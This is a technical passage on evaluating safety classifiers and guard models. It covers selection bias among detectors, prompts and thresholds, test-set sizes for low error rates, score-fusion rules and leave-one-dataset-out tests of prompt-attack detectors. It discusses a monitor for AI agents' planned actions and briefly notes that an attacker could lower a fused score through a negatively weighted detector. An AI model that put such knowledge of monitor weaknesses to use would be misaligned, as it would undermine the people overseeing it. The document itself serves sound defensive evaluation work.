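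Across 14 benchmarks, their estimates for the top position ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a benchmark of only 50 tasks. They checked the method by choosing a winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring it on the other half. The two scores differed by an average of 2.4 points before the correction and 0.7 points after it. None of these benchmarks tests safety classifiers, but the same statistics apply to any score averaged over test items.

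### Where the choice enters

A developer can compare many detectors without realizing it. Testing a probe on ten layers of a model, with four ways of combining the tokens and five random seeds, gives 200 versions. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the bias is smaller than for 200 independent detectors. But the count has to include every version the developer tested and dropped, and a published paper may not mention those versions.

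Each random seed produces a different trained classifier, so part of the best one's advantage may be real and carry over to new data. The rest is selection bias, as with the 100 starting points that Kramár and colleagues compared. Another team that retrains the same design once should expect the average seed's performance, even if the published classifier really is better than average.

Prompted judges involve the same risk, although nobody trains them. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that choosing among prompts on labelled data biases the result on those data, because the bias comes from comparing the prompts.

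*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 language models on mathematics and law questions. Search programs first proposed prompts using separate training questions. On the evaluation questions, the best prompt then scored an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value, depending on the subject and search program. This gap probably overstates the bias. The reference value averages all the proposed prompts with nearly equal weights, so much of the gap may be the best prompt's real advantage.

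In a better comparison from the same experiment, the prompt was chosen on one part of the evaluation questions and scored on the rest, and the scores were averaged over repeated splits. These averages were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the best-prompt scores. Even this difference may slightly overstate the bias, because choosing on fewer questions leads to somewhat worse prompts.

The developer also chooses the fusion weights, and each additional weight gives more freedom to fit the test set's peculiarities. The developer chooses which benchmarks to report as well. Suppose a detector has a true recall of 80% on each of ten benchmarks with 500 attacks each, and the developer reports the average of the seven highest scores. Sampling luck then adds about 0.8 points to the average. If the benchmarks also differ in difficulty, so that the true recalls have a standard deviation of ten points, the average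 rises by almost five points. Larger test sets would not remove that increase, because it comes from leaving out the harder benchmarks.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, found that choosing settings on the test set can help some methods more than others, even when every competing method does it. They examined a common shortcut in which researchers tune a classifier on the first five of 100 random splits and reuse the median settings for all 100. On one dataset, the shortcut lowered one classifier's error rate by 1.0 percentage point and another's by 0.3. In another experiment, it helped most when the method of choosing settings was least reliable, which hid that method's weakness.

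### Thresholds

Some evaluators set the threshold on the test set so that the detector flags exactly 1% of harmless items. With 1,000 harmless items, they place it just below the tenth-highest score. The reported FPR is then 1% however good or bad the detector is. The true FPR at that threshold depends on how typical the highest-scoring harmless items in this sample were. For ten false alarms in 1,000 items, a 95% confidence interval for the true FPR runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

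For a single detector, the true FPR can be higher or lower than 1%, so the reported figure is uncertain but has little bias. This uncertainty also affects recall. The detector from the previous section whose scores follow two normal distributions two standard deviations apart has a recall of 28% at an FPR of 0.5%, 37% at 1% and 46% at 1.8%. A confidence interval for "recall at 1% FPR" that accounts only for the number of attacks omits the uncertainty in the FPR.

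Choosing among several detectors by this metric does bias the result. Suppose 20 detectors are all as good as this one, and the developer sets each detector's threshold at a measured FPR of 1% on its own sample of 1,000 harmless items. Even with unlimited attacks for measuring recall, the highest recall among the 20 would average about 45%. The chosen detector catches 45% of attacks at its threshold, but its true FPR is about 1.7%. At a true FPR of 1%, it would catch 37%, like the others. Using the same harmless items for all 20 would reduce the bias, because their errors would be correlated.

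Choosing the threshold that gives the highest F1 can cause a much larger bias when harmful items are rare. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that, for a detector whose scores are random, flagging everything gives the highest expected F1. With 10 harmful items among 1,000, this F1 is about 2%.

But there is about a 10% chance that at least one of the ten highest-scoring items is harmful. In that case, a threshold just below the first such item gives an F1 of at least 2 × 1 / (10 + 10), or 10%, on the test set. On new data, the same threshold would flag at most about 1% of items, at random, for an expected F1 of at most 1%. The developer would have chosen a threshold that performs worse than flagging everything and reported at least ten times its real F1.

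F1 at a high threshold depends on a handful of flagged items, so a threshold can score well by luck. Lipton and colleagues find accuracy much less vulnerable to this, since it counts every item at every threshold. In their analysis, a threshold that flags a single item can, by luck, beat one that flags everything until the sample has roughly 1/π² items, where π is the prevalence. At a prevalence of 1%, that is about 10,000 items. The risk is much smaller for a good detector on a large, balanced benchmark, where neighbouring thresholds flag many items and give almost the same F1.

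### How many items a low error rate needs

The precision of a low error rate depends mainly on the number of errors in the test. With 10 errors, a 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 times the measured rate. With 100 errors, it runs from about 0.8 to 1.2 times.

| Error rate | Items for about 10 errors | Items for about 100 errors | Items without any error needed to support a lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
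| 10% | 100 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 30,000 |

The last column uses the rule that zero errors in *n* items is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3/*n*. A detector with a true FPR of *p* flags none of *n* harmless items with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This probability falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. A detector that raises no false alarms on 300 harmless prompts could therefore have an FPR of 1%, or 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless prompts.

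These numbers include only harmless items for the FPR and only harmful items for the FNR. They also apply only when the items are independent. If a developer writes ten templates and fills each with 100 different names, the 1,000 prompts may give little more information than ten.

### A small development set: NEXUS

*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that examines the planned actions of tool-using AI agents. It allows the plan, blocks it, asks the user to confirm it or returns it for revision. Fixed rules make most of these decisions. A learned risk score with two thresholds helps to choose between blocking and confirmation, and can trigger a confirmation request when no rule applies.

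The main benchmark has 428 synthetic plans built from nine templates. Hossain and colleagues report using 300 plans for training, 63 for choosing thresholds and 128 for testing. These add up to 491, which is 63 more than the benchmark contains. The simplest explanation is that the test set contains every plan outside the training set, including the 63 used to choose thresholds. If so, almost half of the test plans were also used to choose the thresholds.

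Hossain and colleagues also compare their thresholds with the pair that did best on the development set. They report that their thresholds gave the right action for 66.7% of test plans and the other pair for 65.1%. No whole number out of 128 test plans gives either percentage, but 42 and 41 out of 63 give both. The comparison therefore seems to come from the development set, and the two pairs seem to differ by one plan. Thresholds chosen on the test set would also tend to do well there, so the higher figure cannot confirm that no test information influenced the thresholds, although Hossain and colleagues take it as confirmation.

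The possible overlap probably had little effect on the main results. F1 is about 0.95 at every listed threshold pair because nearly all decisions about whether a plan is safe come from the rules. Adding the risk score raised the share of correct actions on the 128 plans from 36.7% to 64.1%. Two other threshold pairs reached 59.4% and 61.0%, so choosing the thresholds on test plans could explain only a small part of that gain.

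The small number of safe plans is a bigger problem. NEXUS flagged one of the 25 in the test set, so the measured FPR is 4%, with a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 20%. In a separate test, NEXUS flagged none of 100 harmless plans. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 3% on the FPR there, and Hossain and colleagues report a slightly wider two-sided interval that reaches 3.7%.

Sixty-three items is also a small number for choosing settings, even if the test set is separate. Cawley and Talbot trained a classifier on a fixed set of artificial data and chose its two settings on 100 different development sets of 64 items each. Depending on the development set, the resulting classifier ranged from one far too simple for the data to one that fitted random noise. With 256 items per development set, the chosen settings were much closer to the best ones.

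Having more settings to choose made the problem worse. Cawley and Talbot compared a classifier that has one setting for all input features with a version that has a separate setting for each. The flexible version includes the simple one as a special case, so with ideal settings it could not be worse. Yet it was significantly better on only one of 13 datasets and significantly worse on most. On one dataset with 13 features, it scored better on the criterion used to choose settings but had a test error of 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple version. Selection on too little data can therefore produce a worse classifier as well as an inflated result.

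### Remedies and their costs

A separate development set removes selection bias from the test result, but it uses up data. In the earlier example of 20 detectors whose true recalls vary by two points around 80%, if the developer chooses on 250 attacks and tests on the other 250, the test result is unbiased, but its standard error rises from about 1.7 to 2.4 points. The choice is also less reliable, so the winner's true recall averages 82.3% instead of 82.8%. This loss is small but grows when harmful examples are scarce.

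Nested cross-validation uses all the data both to choose settings and to measure performance, since each round runs its own cross-validation on the training data to choose the settings. Cawley and Talbot compared it with the common practice of choosing settings once on all the data, then running ordinary cross-validation. The common practice gave lower error rates on all 13 datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, even though the classifier had only two settings to tune. On many datasets, this bias was about as large as the typical difference between competing methods.

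The main drawback of nested cross-validation is the computing it requires. Comparing 20 settings with five folds takes 100 training runs, while the nested version takes 500, plus five to train the chosen detectors. Cawley and Talbot argued in 2010 that faster computers had left little excuse for avoiding it. This is true for probes, but 505 training runs are rarely practical for a guard model with billions of parameters. Another drawback is that each round may select different settings, so the result describes the procedure of choosing and training rather than the one detector that the developer releases.

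A threshold fixed in advance needs no extra test data. The developer can take it from the cost formula if the detector is calibrated, or from a development set, and then use the test set only to measure the FPR. The measured FPR may miss the target, for example 1.6% instead of 1%, but an operator who installs the detector faces the same uncertainty. A missed target makes the detector harder to compare with others, so the developer can also publish the ROC curve.

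Bootstrap methods estimate uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the existing test items, with replacement. An ordinary bootstrap that resamples only the winner's results gives an interval around the inflated value. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, repeat the selection in every sample instead. They start with a table of predictions that has one row per item and one column per version of the detector, where no version has trained on the items it scores. The steps are as follows, as explained in *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML* (2024):

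1. Draw as many rows as the table has, with replacement. This leaves out about 37% of the original rows.
2. Find the version that does best on the drawn rows.
3. Measure that version on the rows left out.
4. Repeat many times. The average gives the corrected result, and the spread gives an interval.

This requires no further training, so it takes far less compute than nested cross-validation. Tsamardinos and colleagues also report that it has smaller bias and variance. But the developer has to keep the predictions of every version, including the failed ones, because the method cannot correct for versions missing from the table.

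Near ties between versions can also make bootstrap intervals unreliable, because a tiny change in the data changes which version wins. To address this, Xu and colleagues draw bootstrap samples smaller than the benchmark (268 of 500 items for SWE-bench Verified) and scale the estimated bias down to match the full benchmark size. They warn that the correction can still be too small or too large when the differences between models are about as large as the sampling error.

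## Theory: how the scores of several detectors are combined

Two detectors rarely make exactly the same mistakes, so using both can catch more harmful items at the same false positive rate (FPR). Statistical theory gives the best way to combine their scores, but it requires knowing how the scores vary together, which developers can only estimate. Practical rules instead use simplifying assumptions or weights fitted to labelled data, and these weights can overfit.

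*Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) uses "model fusion" to mean merging the parameters of several guard models into one model, not combining their scores. The merged model gives a single verdict.

### The best possible rule

Suppose *N* detectors give an item the scores *s*₁ to *s*_N. The joint likelihood ratio (LR) applies to the whole combination of scores:

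LR = *f*(*s*₁, …, *s*_N | harmful) / *f*(*s*₁, …, *s*_N | harmless)

By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, flagging the items with the highest LR gives the best possible recall at any fixed FPR. If we divide all possible combinations of scores into small cells, flagging a cell raises recall by the fraction of all harmful items that fall in it, and raises the FPR by the fraction of all harmless items that do. The LR is therefore the recall gained per unit of FPR, so an operator with a fixed FPR limit gets the most recall by flagging the cells with the highest LR first. *Fusion by Logistic Regression* (Fellner, Ulery and colleagues, 2006) applies the lemma to the fusion of face and fingerprint scores.

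The best combination of detectors can never be worse than the best single detector, because one possible rule is to ignore all the others. If a fused system performs worse than one of its detectors, the cause is the fusion rule or its weights.

The difficulty is estimating the LR. Dividing each of five detectors' scores into ten ranges gives 100,000 cells, far more than most developers have harmful examples. *Likelihood ratio based biometric score fusion* (2008) models the distributions with mixtures of normal curves, which can represent correlated scores on arbitrary scales. A simpler approach is to assume that the detectors' errors are independent. The joint LR is then the product of the individual likelihood ratios *r*₁ to *r*_N, and its logarithm is a sum:

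log LR = log *r*₁ + … + log *r*_N

Fellner and colleagues expect little improvement from modelling mild dependence. Stronger dependence makes the sum of the detectors' log LRs overconfident, because it counts the same evidence more than once. For two equally good detectors with normally distributed scores and correlation ρ, the correct log LR is the sum divided by 1 + ρ. This equals the full sum when their errors are independent and the average when their errors are identical. The correlation doesn't change how the sum ranks inputs, but it does change the correct threshold for the sum.

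### Practical rules and the scales they need

In the table, *t* is a threshold on the fused score and *t*ᵢ a threshold for detector *i*.

| Rule | Flag the item if | What the rule needs |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (*s*₁ + … + *s*_N) / *N* > *t* | A common scale and detectors of similar quality |
| Maximum | the largest of *s*₁, …, *s*_N > *t* | A common scale, especially for high scores |
| "Any" | *s*ᵢ > *t*ᵢ for at least one detector | Thresholds chosen for the FPR of the whole system |
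| Majority vote | *s*ᵢ > *t*ᵢ for more than *N*/2 detectors | Thresholds chosen for the FPR of the whole system |
| Logistic regression | *w*₀ + *w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*_N*s*_N > log β | Labelled data on which no detector was trained |

Averaging fails when detectors score on different scales. If a guard model gives probabilities between 0 and 1 and a probe gives raw scores between −20 and 20, the probe's score determines the result in almost every case. *Evaluation of Selected Biometric Fusion Techniques* (Ulery, Fellner et al., 2006) compared eight fusion rules on face and fingerprint scores at a false positive rate of 0.01%. Adding raw scores worked well for two fingers scored by the same program but was unreliable for other pairs. Rescaling each detector's scores by the mean and standard deviation of its scores on negative examples often helped, but combining a weak detector with a strong one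 could still give worse results than using the strong one alone.

Detector scores can be put on a common scale as either probabilities or log-likelihood ratios. The two carry the same information, but Poh (2006) considers log-likelihood ratios much more useful in practice because their distribution is easier to approximate. The choice also affects averages. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999999 differ by only about 0.01, but the odds of harm are about 10,000 times higher at 0.999999. This difference barely changes an average of probabilities but substantially changes an average of log-likelihood ratios. *Revisiting and Improving Scoring Fusion for Spoofing-aware Speaker Verification* (2024) combined a speaker verifier with a detector of fake speech and found that calibrating both before fusion helped, especially when the fusion was a simple weighted sum.

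Taking the maximum score is the same as using the "any" rule with one threshold for all detectors. If one detector usually gives harmless items higher scores than the others do, it will cause most of the false alarms. Ulery and colleagues avoided this by converting each score into the FPR that a threshold at that score would produce, so every detector had the same FPR at a shared threshold.

The "any" rule and majority voting need only verdicts, so they suit guards that write "unsafe" without a score. But verdicts discard information, since a score just below the threshold counts the same as a score of zero. *Hybrid Fusion for Biometrics Combining Score level and Decision level Fusion* warns that combining verdicts can make results worse when the detectors differ greatly in quality. As a remedy, it describes choosing the detectors' thresholds jointly to minimize the miss rate at a given FPR.

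### Logistic regression

Logistic regression estimates the log LR directly as a weighted sum of scores. Brümmer, Burget and colleagues (2007), in *Fusion of heterogeneous speaker recognition systems in the STBU submission*, used it to combine up to 11 speaker-recognition systems from four organisations. Each system scored whether two telephone recordings came from the same person, so same-speaker pairs take the place of harmful items. The fused score is

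*s* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*_N*s*_N

With *r* = e^*s* as the likelihood ratio implied by this score, and β as the weight of the FPR in the normalised detection cost, the fitted weights minimise

loss = 1/(1 + β) × [mean of log(1 + β/*r*) over harmful items] + β/(1 + β) × [mean of log(1 + *r*/β) over harmless items]

When β is 1, this loss is the same as Cllr except for the base of the logarithm. Brümmer and colleagues set β to 9.9, which follows from NIST's assumptions that prevalence is 1% and that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, but they found that the exact value made little difference. Any local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum, so a standard optimiser can find the best weights.

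The same fit also calibrates the fused score. The relative sizes of the weights determine the ranking, while their overall size and the constant *w*₀ put the result on the log-likelihood-ratio scale. The operator can then use the theoretical threshold log β, here 2.29, and change it without refitting when costs or prevalence change. The method also handles missing scores. Some systems could not score every pair of recordings, so Brümmer and colleagues first calibrated each system separately and then entered 0, meaning no evidence either way, for each missing score.

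Logistic regression is still a standard fusion method in speaker recognition. In *Entropy-aware logistic regression for fusion of large-scale speaker recognition systems*, Bousquet and Rouvier (2026) trained three neural network designs on three datasets each and combined the nine resulting systems. They fitted the weights on a development set and tested on 2,000 other speakers. The best single system had an equal error rate of 2.32%, and fusing all nine lowered it to 1.60%. Fusing only the three versions of the best design gave 1.72%, so the other six systems added little.

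### How much a second detector helps

Take two detectors like the one in the earlier examples, with normally distributed scores, a separation of two standard deviations and 37% recall at an FPR of 1%. The average of their scores has the same difference in means but a smaller spread, so its separation in standard deviations is

2 / √((1 + ρ)/2)

| Correlation ρ | Separation of the average | Recall at 1% FPR |
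|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 2.31 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 2.05 | 39% |
| 1 (same as one detector) | 2.00 | 37% |

Here ρ is the correlation between the detectors' scores within each class, calculated separately for harmless and harmful items. Developers can easily overestimate it by calculating it over all items together. On a test set that is half harmful, these detectors would have an overall correlation of 0.5 even if their errors were independent, because both give harmful items higher scores.

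With two detectors whose errors are independent, the "any" rule roughly doubles the FPR. If each detector's threshold is set to an FPR of 1%, the system flags 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% of harmless items and catches 61% of harmful ones. To bring the system's FPR back to 1%, the developer has to set each detector to about 0.5%. Requiring both detectors to agree lowers the system's FPR, so each can run at 10% while the system stays at 1%. The next table compares the rules for independent detectors of equal quality, with the system's FPR at 1%.

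| Rule | Recall, two detectors | Recall, three detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 69% | 87% |
| Majority vote | 58% (both must flag) | 74% |
| Flag if all detectors flag | 58% | 70% |
| Flag if any detector flags | 49% | 56% |

Ulery and colleagues similarly found that the equivalent of "flag if all flag" did well in every combination, while the equivalent of "flag if any flags" did poorly. In one test with a face score and a more accurate fingerprint score, the "any" rule was no better than the face score alone.

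The "any" rule does better than averaging when each detector detects a different kind of harm. Suppose half of all harmful items are hate speech and half are prompt injections, and each detector separates only one kind from harmless text, again by two standard deviations. At an FPR of 1%, averaging the scores catches only 18% of harmful items, because one detector's low score pulls down the other's high score. The "any" rule catches 29%. If the errors are independent, the joint LR is the average of the two likelihood ratios, not of their logarithms. The larger ratio dominates that average, so the best rule behaves much like taking the maximum.

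### When another detector makes things worse

Equal weights can reduce performance if one detector is weaker. Suppose one detector separates the classes by two standard deviations and the other by only one. If their errors are independent, averaging their scores raises recall at 1% FPR from 37% for the better detector alone to 42%, and the best weights raise it to 46%. If the correlation is 0.5, averaging lowers recall to 28%, and the best weight for the weaker detector is exactly zero.

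At correlations above 0.5, the best weight for the weaker detector is negative. The weaker detector then cancels errors it shares with the better one. *I4U System Description for NIST SRE'20 CTS Challenge* (2022) reports several negative weights in a fitted fusion of speaker-recognition systems, and explains that the systems with these weights corrected an otherwise overconfident result. In a safety classifier, a negative weight is risky because an attacker can lower the fused score by raising that detector's score.

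Combining scores can make the ranking worse even when the weights are fitted on separate data. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested this in image classification rather than harm detection, by predicting which of a classifier's answers were wrong. The classifier made 708 errors on 10,000 test images. One logistic regression combined the classifier's highest class probability with the entropy of its class probabilities, which measures how spread out they are. Another also used the distance between the classifier's internal representation of the image and the average representation for the predicted class.

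| Signals | AUC for finding errors | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability and entropy | 0.924 | 0.026 | 0.0533 |
| Probability, entropy and distance | 0.881 | 0.019 | 0.0535 |

Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed error rates, and the Brier score is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. Lower is better for both. Adding the third signal left calibration about the same but clearly worsened the ranking. Among the 5,000 images that each fusion scored as safest, the two-signal version missed 8 errors and the three-signal version missed 34. Distance alone had an AUC of 0.822, so it did carry some information.

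Gogulapati suggests, but did not test, that the cause comes from the many images on which the classifier was almost certain. Small differences in certainty among these images helped to identify errors, and the distance signal may have scrambled their order. This would have little effect on the calibration measures, since all these images have a predicted error rate near zero. The result comes from a single training run, and the 1,000 images used to fit the weights included only 76 errors. A stronger distance measure or more data might have given a different result.

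A developer could easily overlook such a failure, because an extra signal can never worsen the quantity that the regression minimises on the fitting data. The regression could always give that signal a weight of zero. The developer has to compare the versions with and without the signal on held-out data, using the detection cost or recall at the intended operating point.

### How fusion inflates results

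**Fitting the weights on test data** biases the measured performance upward, by an amount that depends on the number of detectors and the number of harmful items. Suppose a developer combines one detector that separates the classes by two standard deviations with 19 that give random scores, and fits the weights on a test set of 100 harmful and 900 harmless items. On that test set, the fused system catches about 40% of harmful items at an FPR of 1%, compared with 37% for the good detector alone. On new data it catches only about 35%, so the fusion appears to help when it actually makes detection worse. With two good detectors and the same test set, the bias would be negligible.

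In the experiment by Brümmer and colleagues, the fusion's advantage shrank on new data. They fitted the weights on NIST's 2005 data and tested them on its 2006 data. On the 2005 English recordings, the fusion of ten systems had a normalised minimum cost of 0.096, 37% below that of the best single system. On the 2006 English recordings, its cost was 0.126, 21% below that of the best single system. Overfitting the 11 fitted parameters probably explains only part of the smaller advantage, because the recordings also differed between the two years.

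Using test results to choose which detectors to combine produces the same selection bias as reporting the best of many single detectors. Ten candidate detectors form 1,013 combinations of two or more, including 45 pairs. The bias is smaller than it would be for 1,013 independent systems because the combinations share detectors, but it is present even if the developer simply averages the scores without fitting weights.

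Brümmer and colleagues later enlarged their fusion to 31 systems and lowered the equal error rate on the 2006 English data from 2.3% to 1.7%. They added 21 systems from six other teams in the 2006 evaluation and wrote that these systems "performed well". If they judged this by the 2006 results, they chose the systems partly on the test data. Much of the gain could still be real, because the other teams' systems probably made different errors.

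If the fusion weights are fitted on data that a detector was trained on, a detector that has overfitted looks almost perfect there, and the regression gives it too much weight. For example, suppose detector A separates the classes by four standard deviations on its training data but by only one on new data. Detector B separates them by two on both, and the two detectors' errors are independent. Weights fitted on A's training data give A twice the weight of B. At an FPR of 1%, the fusion then has 98% recall on A's training data but only 30% on new data, where B alone has 37%. With correct weights, the fusion would have 46% on new data.

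A clean test set would show the 30%, so the published result would be accurate, but the system would be worse than necessary. The result is inflated only if the developer reports performance on the data used for fitting. Brümmer and colleagues did not use the 2005 data to train their systems because scores on training data would have been "over-optimistic".

However, they did tune one system on the 2005 data. During the test, this system updated its model of a speaker by adding recordings that it classified as coming from that speaker, and the team used the 2005 data to choose two settings for these updates. Adding the system to the fusion lowered the normalised minimum cost from 0.096 to 0.070 on the 2005 English recordings, but raised it from 0.126 to 0.132 on the 2006 recordings. The team attributes the disappointing result to wrong updates, which were more than ten times as frequent in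 2006, partly because of poor calibration. A test on the 2005 data alone would have shown a large gain that did not carry over to 2006.

Comparing systems at different operating points can overstate the benefit of combining detectors. With both thresholds left at an FPR of 1%, the "any" rule appears to raise recall from 37% to 61%. But its combined FPR is 2%, and one detector alone would catch 48% at that rate. More than 40% of the apparent gain therefore comes from allowing more false positives. This effect grows with the number of detectors because the combined FPR rises, reaching 4.9% for five independent detectors at 1% each.

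Calibration can also distort the comparison. Bousquet and Rouvier report that Cllr fell from about 0.80 for single systems to 0.15 for all nine fused, a much larger improvement than in the equal error rate. The single systems' scores were uncalibrated similarities, while logistic regression calibrates the scores it fuses. Most of the fall in Cllr therefore probably comes from calibration, which could also have been applied to each system separately.

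Averaging detectors' scores helps less if their errors become more correlated on new data. Suppose two detectors have independent errors on the development set, and the developer sets a threshold on their average score that gives an FPR of 1% and a recall of 69%. On new data, each detector separates the classes as well as before, but the correlation between their errors is 0.5. The average now varies more among harmless items, so the same threshold gives an FPR of 2.9% and a recall of 66%. Restoring the FPR to 1% would reduce recall to 49%. Checking each detector separately would not reveal the problem.

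Such a rise is plausible when detectors share a base model or training data. An unfamiliar language or a new way of disguising text could then cause all of them to make errors at once. Correlations can also differ between the two classes. Fellner and colleagues found correlations of 0.17 to 0.47 between the scores of different fingers when both sets of prints came from the same person, and 0.04 to 0.20 when they came from different people. A correlation measured on harmless prompts may therefore be a poor guide to how often detectors miss the same attacks.

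New data can also shift the scores of all members in the same direction. In the 2006 test, the fused system of Brümmer and colleagues ranked non-English pairs about as well as English ones, with equal error rates of 2.5% and 2.3%. But its normalised actual cost was 0.155 on the English pairs and 1.28 on the non-English ones, which is worse than using no system. The team suspects that the mostly English reference speakers used to normalise the scores made non-English scores too high. Fusion could not correct this shift because many members shared it.

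### Fitting the weights correctly

The simplest sound procedure uses separate data for each stage, as Brümmer and colleagues planned: older recordings to train the systems, the 2005 recordings to fit the weights, and the 2006 recordings for the test. A developer with less data can use out-of-fold scores instead, meaning scores from versions of a detector that did not train on the item:

1. Set the test set aside, and keep near copies of its items out of the remaining data.
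2. Divide the remaining data into folds, with related items, such as prompts from one template, in the same fold.
3. For each fold, train every detector on the other folds and score the items in the fold left out.
4. Use these scores to choose the members, fit the weights and set the threshold.
5. Retrain the chosen detectors on all the remaining data, keeping the weights and threshold fixed.
6. Run the fused system and each member on the test set once, and compare them at thresholds set for the same FPR on the development data.

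With 5,000 items, the regression then learns from 5,000 rows of scores. A single split that kept 1,000 items for fitting the weights would give it only 1,000 rows.

The scores in step 4 come from detectors that trained on less data than the final ones, so the final detectors may score items on a slightly different scale. This can shift the FPR at the fixed threshold. To avoid this, the developer can keep the versions from all the folds and average their scores, but with five folds this takes five times as much computing in use. Recalibrating on a small extra set takes less computing. The fused system's performance on the out-of-fold scores is not a test result, so a developer without a separate test set needs nested cross-validation that includes the fusion steps.

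Out-of-fold training often takes too much compute for large guard models, and it is impossible for a guard that the developer downloads or rents, because its training is already complete. The developer then needs labelled data that the guard's maker did not use. Makers don't always publish their training data, so the safest option is to collect new prompts after the guard's release.

If labelled data are too scarce to fit weights reliably, equal weights on calibrated scores may work better than fitted ones. Bousquet and Rouvier similarly added a second regression that accounts for how reliable each recording is, and gave the two regressions equal weight to avoid overtuning. The equal error rate still fell from 1.60% to 1.44%. Fixed weights add no selection bias if the developer chooses them before seeing the test results.

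## Experiments that hold out whole datasets

In leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO), the evaluator trains a classifier on all but one dataset, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. This measures how the classifier performs on sources it has never seen, which a random split does not do because its test data comes from the training sources.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used LODO to test detectors of prompt attacks, here meaning harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract secrets. Fomin works at the security company Zenity and published the study at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR. LODO was already standard in research on how models handle unfamiliar data, and the study adds a measurement of how much worse these detectors perform under it.

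### How a classifier can learn the dataset instead of the attack

The benchmark has 18 datasets with about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. Fomin merged two datasets that share a system prompt, which left 17 to hold out. Six of these contain only malicious prompts, five only harmless ones, and six both.

If all the items in a dataset have the same label, any feature that identifies the dataset also predicts the label. Every item in Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, is malicious and comes with the same system prompt. A classifier can therefore do well on Mosscap by recognising the system prompt, without learning what an extraction attempt looks like. Similarly, it can learn to label text formatted like the Enron company emails as harmless.

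Suppose a classifier always identified which dataset an item came from and scored the item only by the malicious share of that dataset. Given the benchmark's composition, it would classify about 90% of items correctly under a random split and have an AUC of about 0.97. It could not tell attacks from harmless prompts within any dataset, and it would have no basis for scoring items from a new one.

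### How much performance drops

Fomin's main classifier is a linear probe on the final-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the user's message. It had an AUC of 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation and 0.997 on official test splits, but only 0.912 under LODO. A smaller training set cannot explain the drop, because LODO withholds at most 14% of the data in each round (the share of the largest dataset, BIPIA), while five-fold cross-validation withholds 20%.

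| Language model | Cross-validation AUC | LODO AUC | Reported gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The printed AUCs for the smallest model differ by 16.9 points, not 16.5, which is more than rounding can explain.

A gap of 8.4 points in AUC can mean a much larger loss of recall at a low false positive rate (FPR). If the scores for the two classes followed normal distributions with equal spread, an AUC of 0.996 would mean about 86% recall at an FPR of 0.4%, and an AUC of 0.912 about 23%. The probe's measured LODO recall at that FPR was of the same order, at 20% for jailbreaks, 21% for indirect injections (those hidden in emails, documents and similar material) and 46% for plainly harmful requests.

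Six of the datasets have official test splits, which allow a direct comparison of accuracy at a threshold of 0.5.

| Dataset | Content | Accuracy, official test split | Accuracy, LODO | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Mixed | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | All malicious | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | Mixed | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | All harmless | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
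| Deepset | Mixed | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | Mixed | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The mixed datasets have both the largest and the smallest gaps, so single-label datasets do not fully explain the gaps. Fomin reports an average gap of 12.5 points over five mixed datasets, which rises to 41.1 with BIPIA included. Those two averages imply a gap of about 91 points on BIPIA, which is impossible for a probe with a LODO accuracy of 63.1% on that dataset. The averages probably come from a different layer, because accuracy on BIPIA was below 8% at two earlier layers. The table of official splits is better evidence than these averages.

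Results under LODO also vary widely between datasets and models. On datasets with only malicious examples, accuracy equals recall. The Llama probe's recall ranged from 42.8% on HarmBench to 98.9% on InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in tool outputs. With Qwen-3.5-2B, recall on InjecAgent was 0%. With the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, it was 28.7% or 64.8%, depending on the layer. Cross-validation did not reveal such failures, since all four models in the first table had AUCs of at least 0.996.

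### Whether dataset shortcuts explain the drop

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label only because of how someone assembled the data. To see whether the activations contain the information needed for such shortcuts, Fomin trained classifiers to name the dataset that an item came from. Using the raw activations that the main probe reads, accuracy was 89.1%. It was 96.6% using the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. Guessing among the 18 datasets would give 5.6%. The activations clearly contain the information, but this does not prove that the attack detector relies on it.

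Fomin then looked for individual shortcuts among the autoencoder's features. If *w* is a feature's weight in a detector trained on all the data, and *w*₋ᵢ its weight when dataset *i* is left out, then

retention = the smallest value of *w*₋ᵢ / *w* over all datasets *i*

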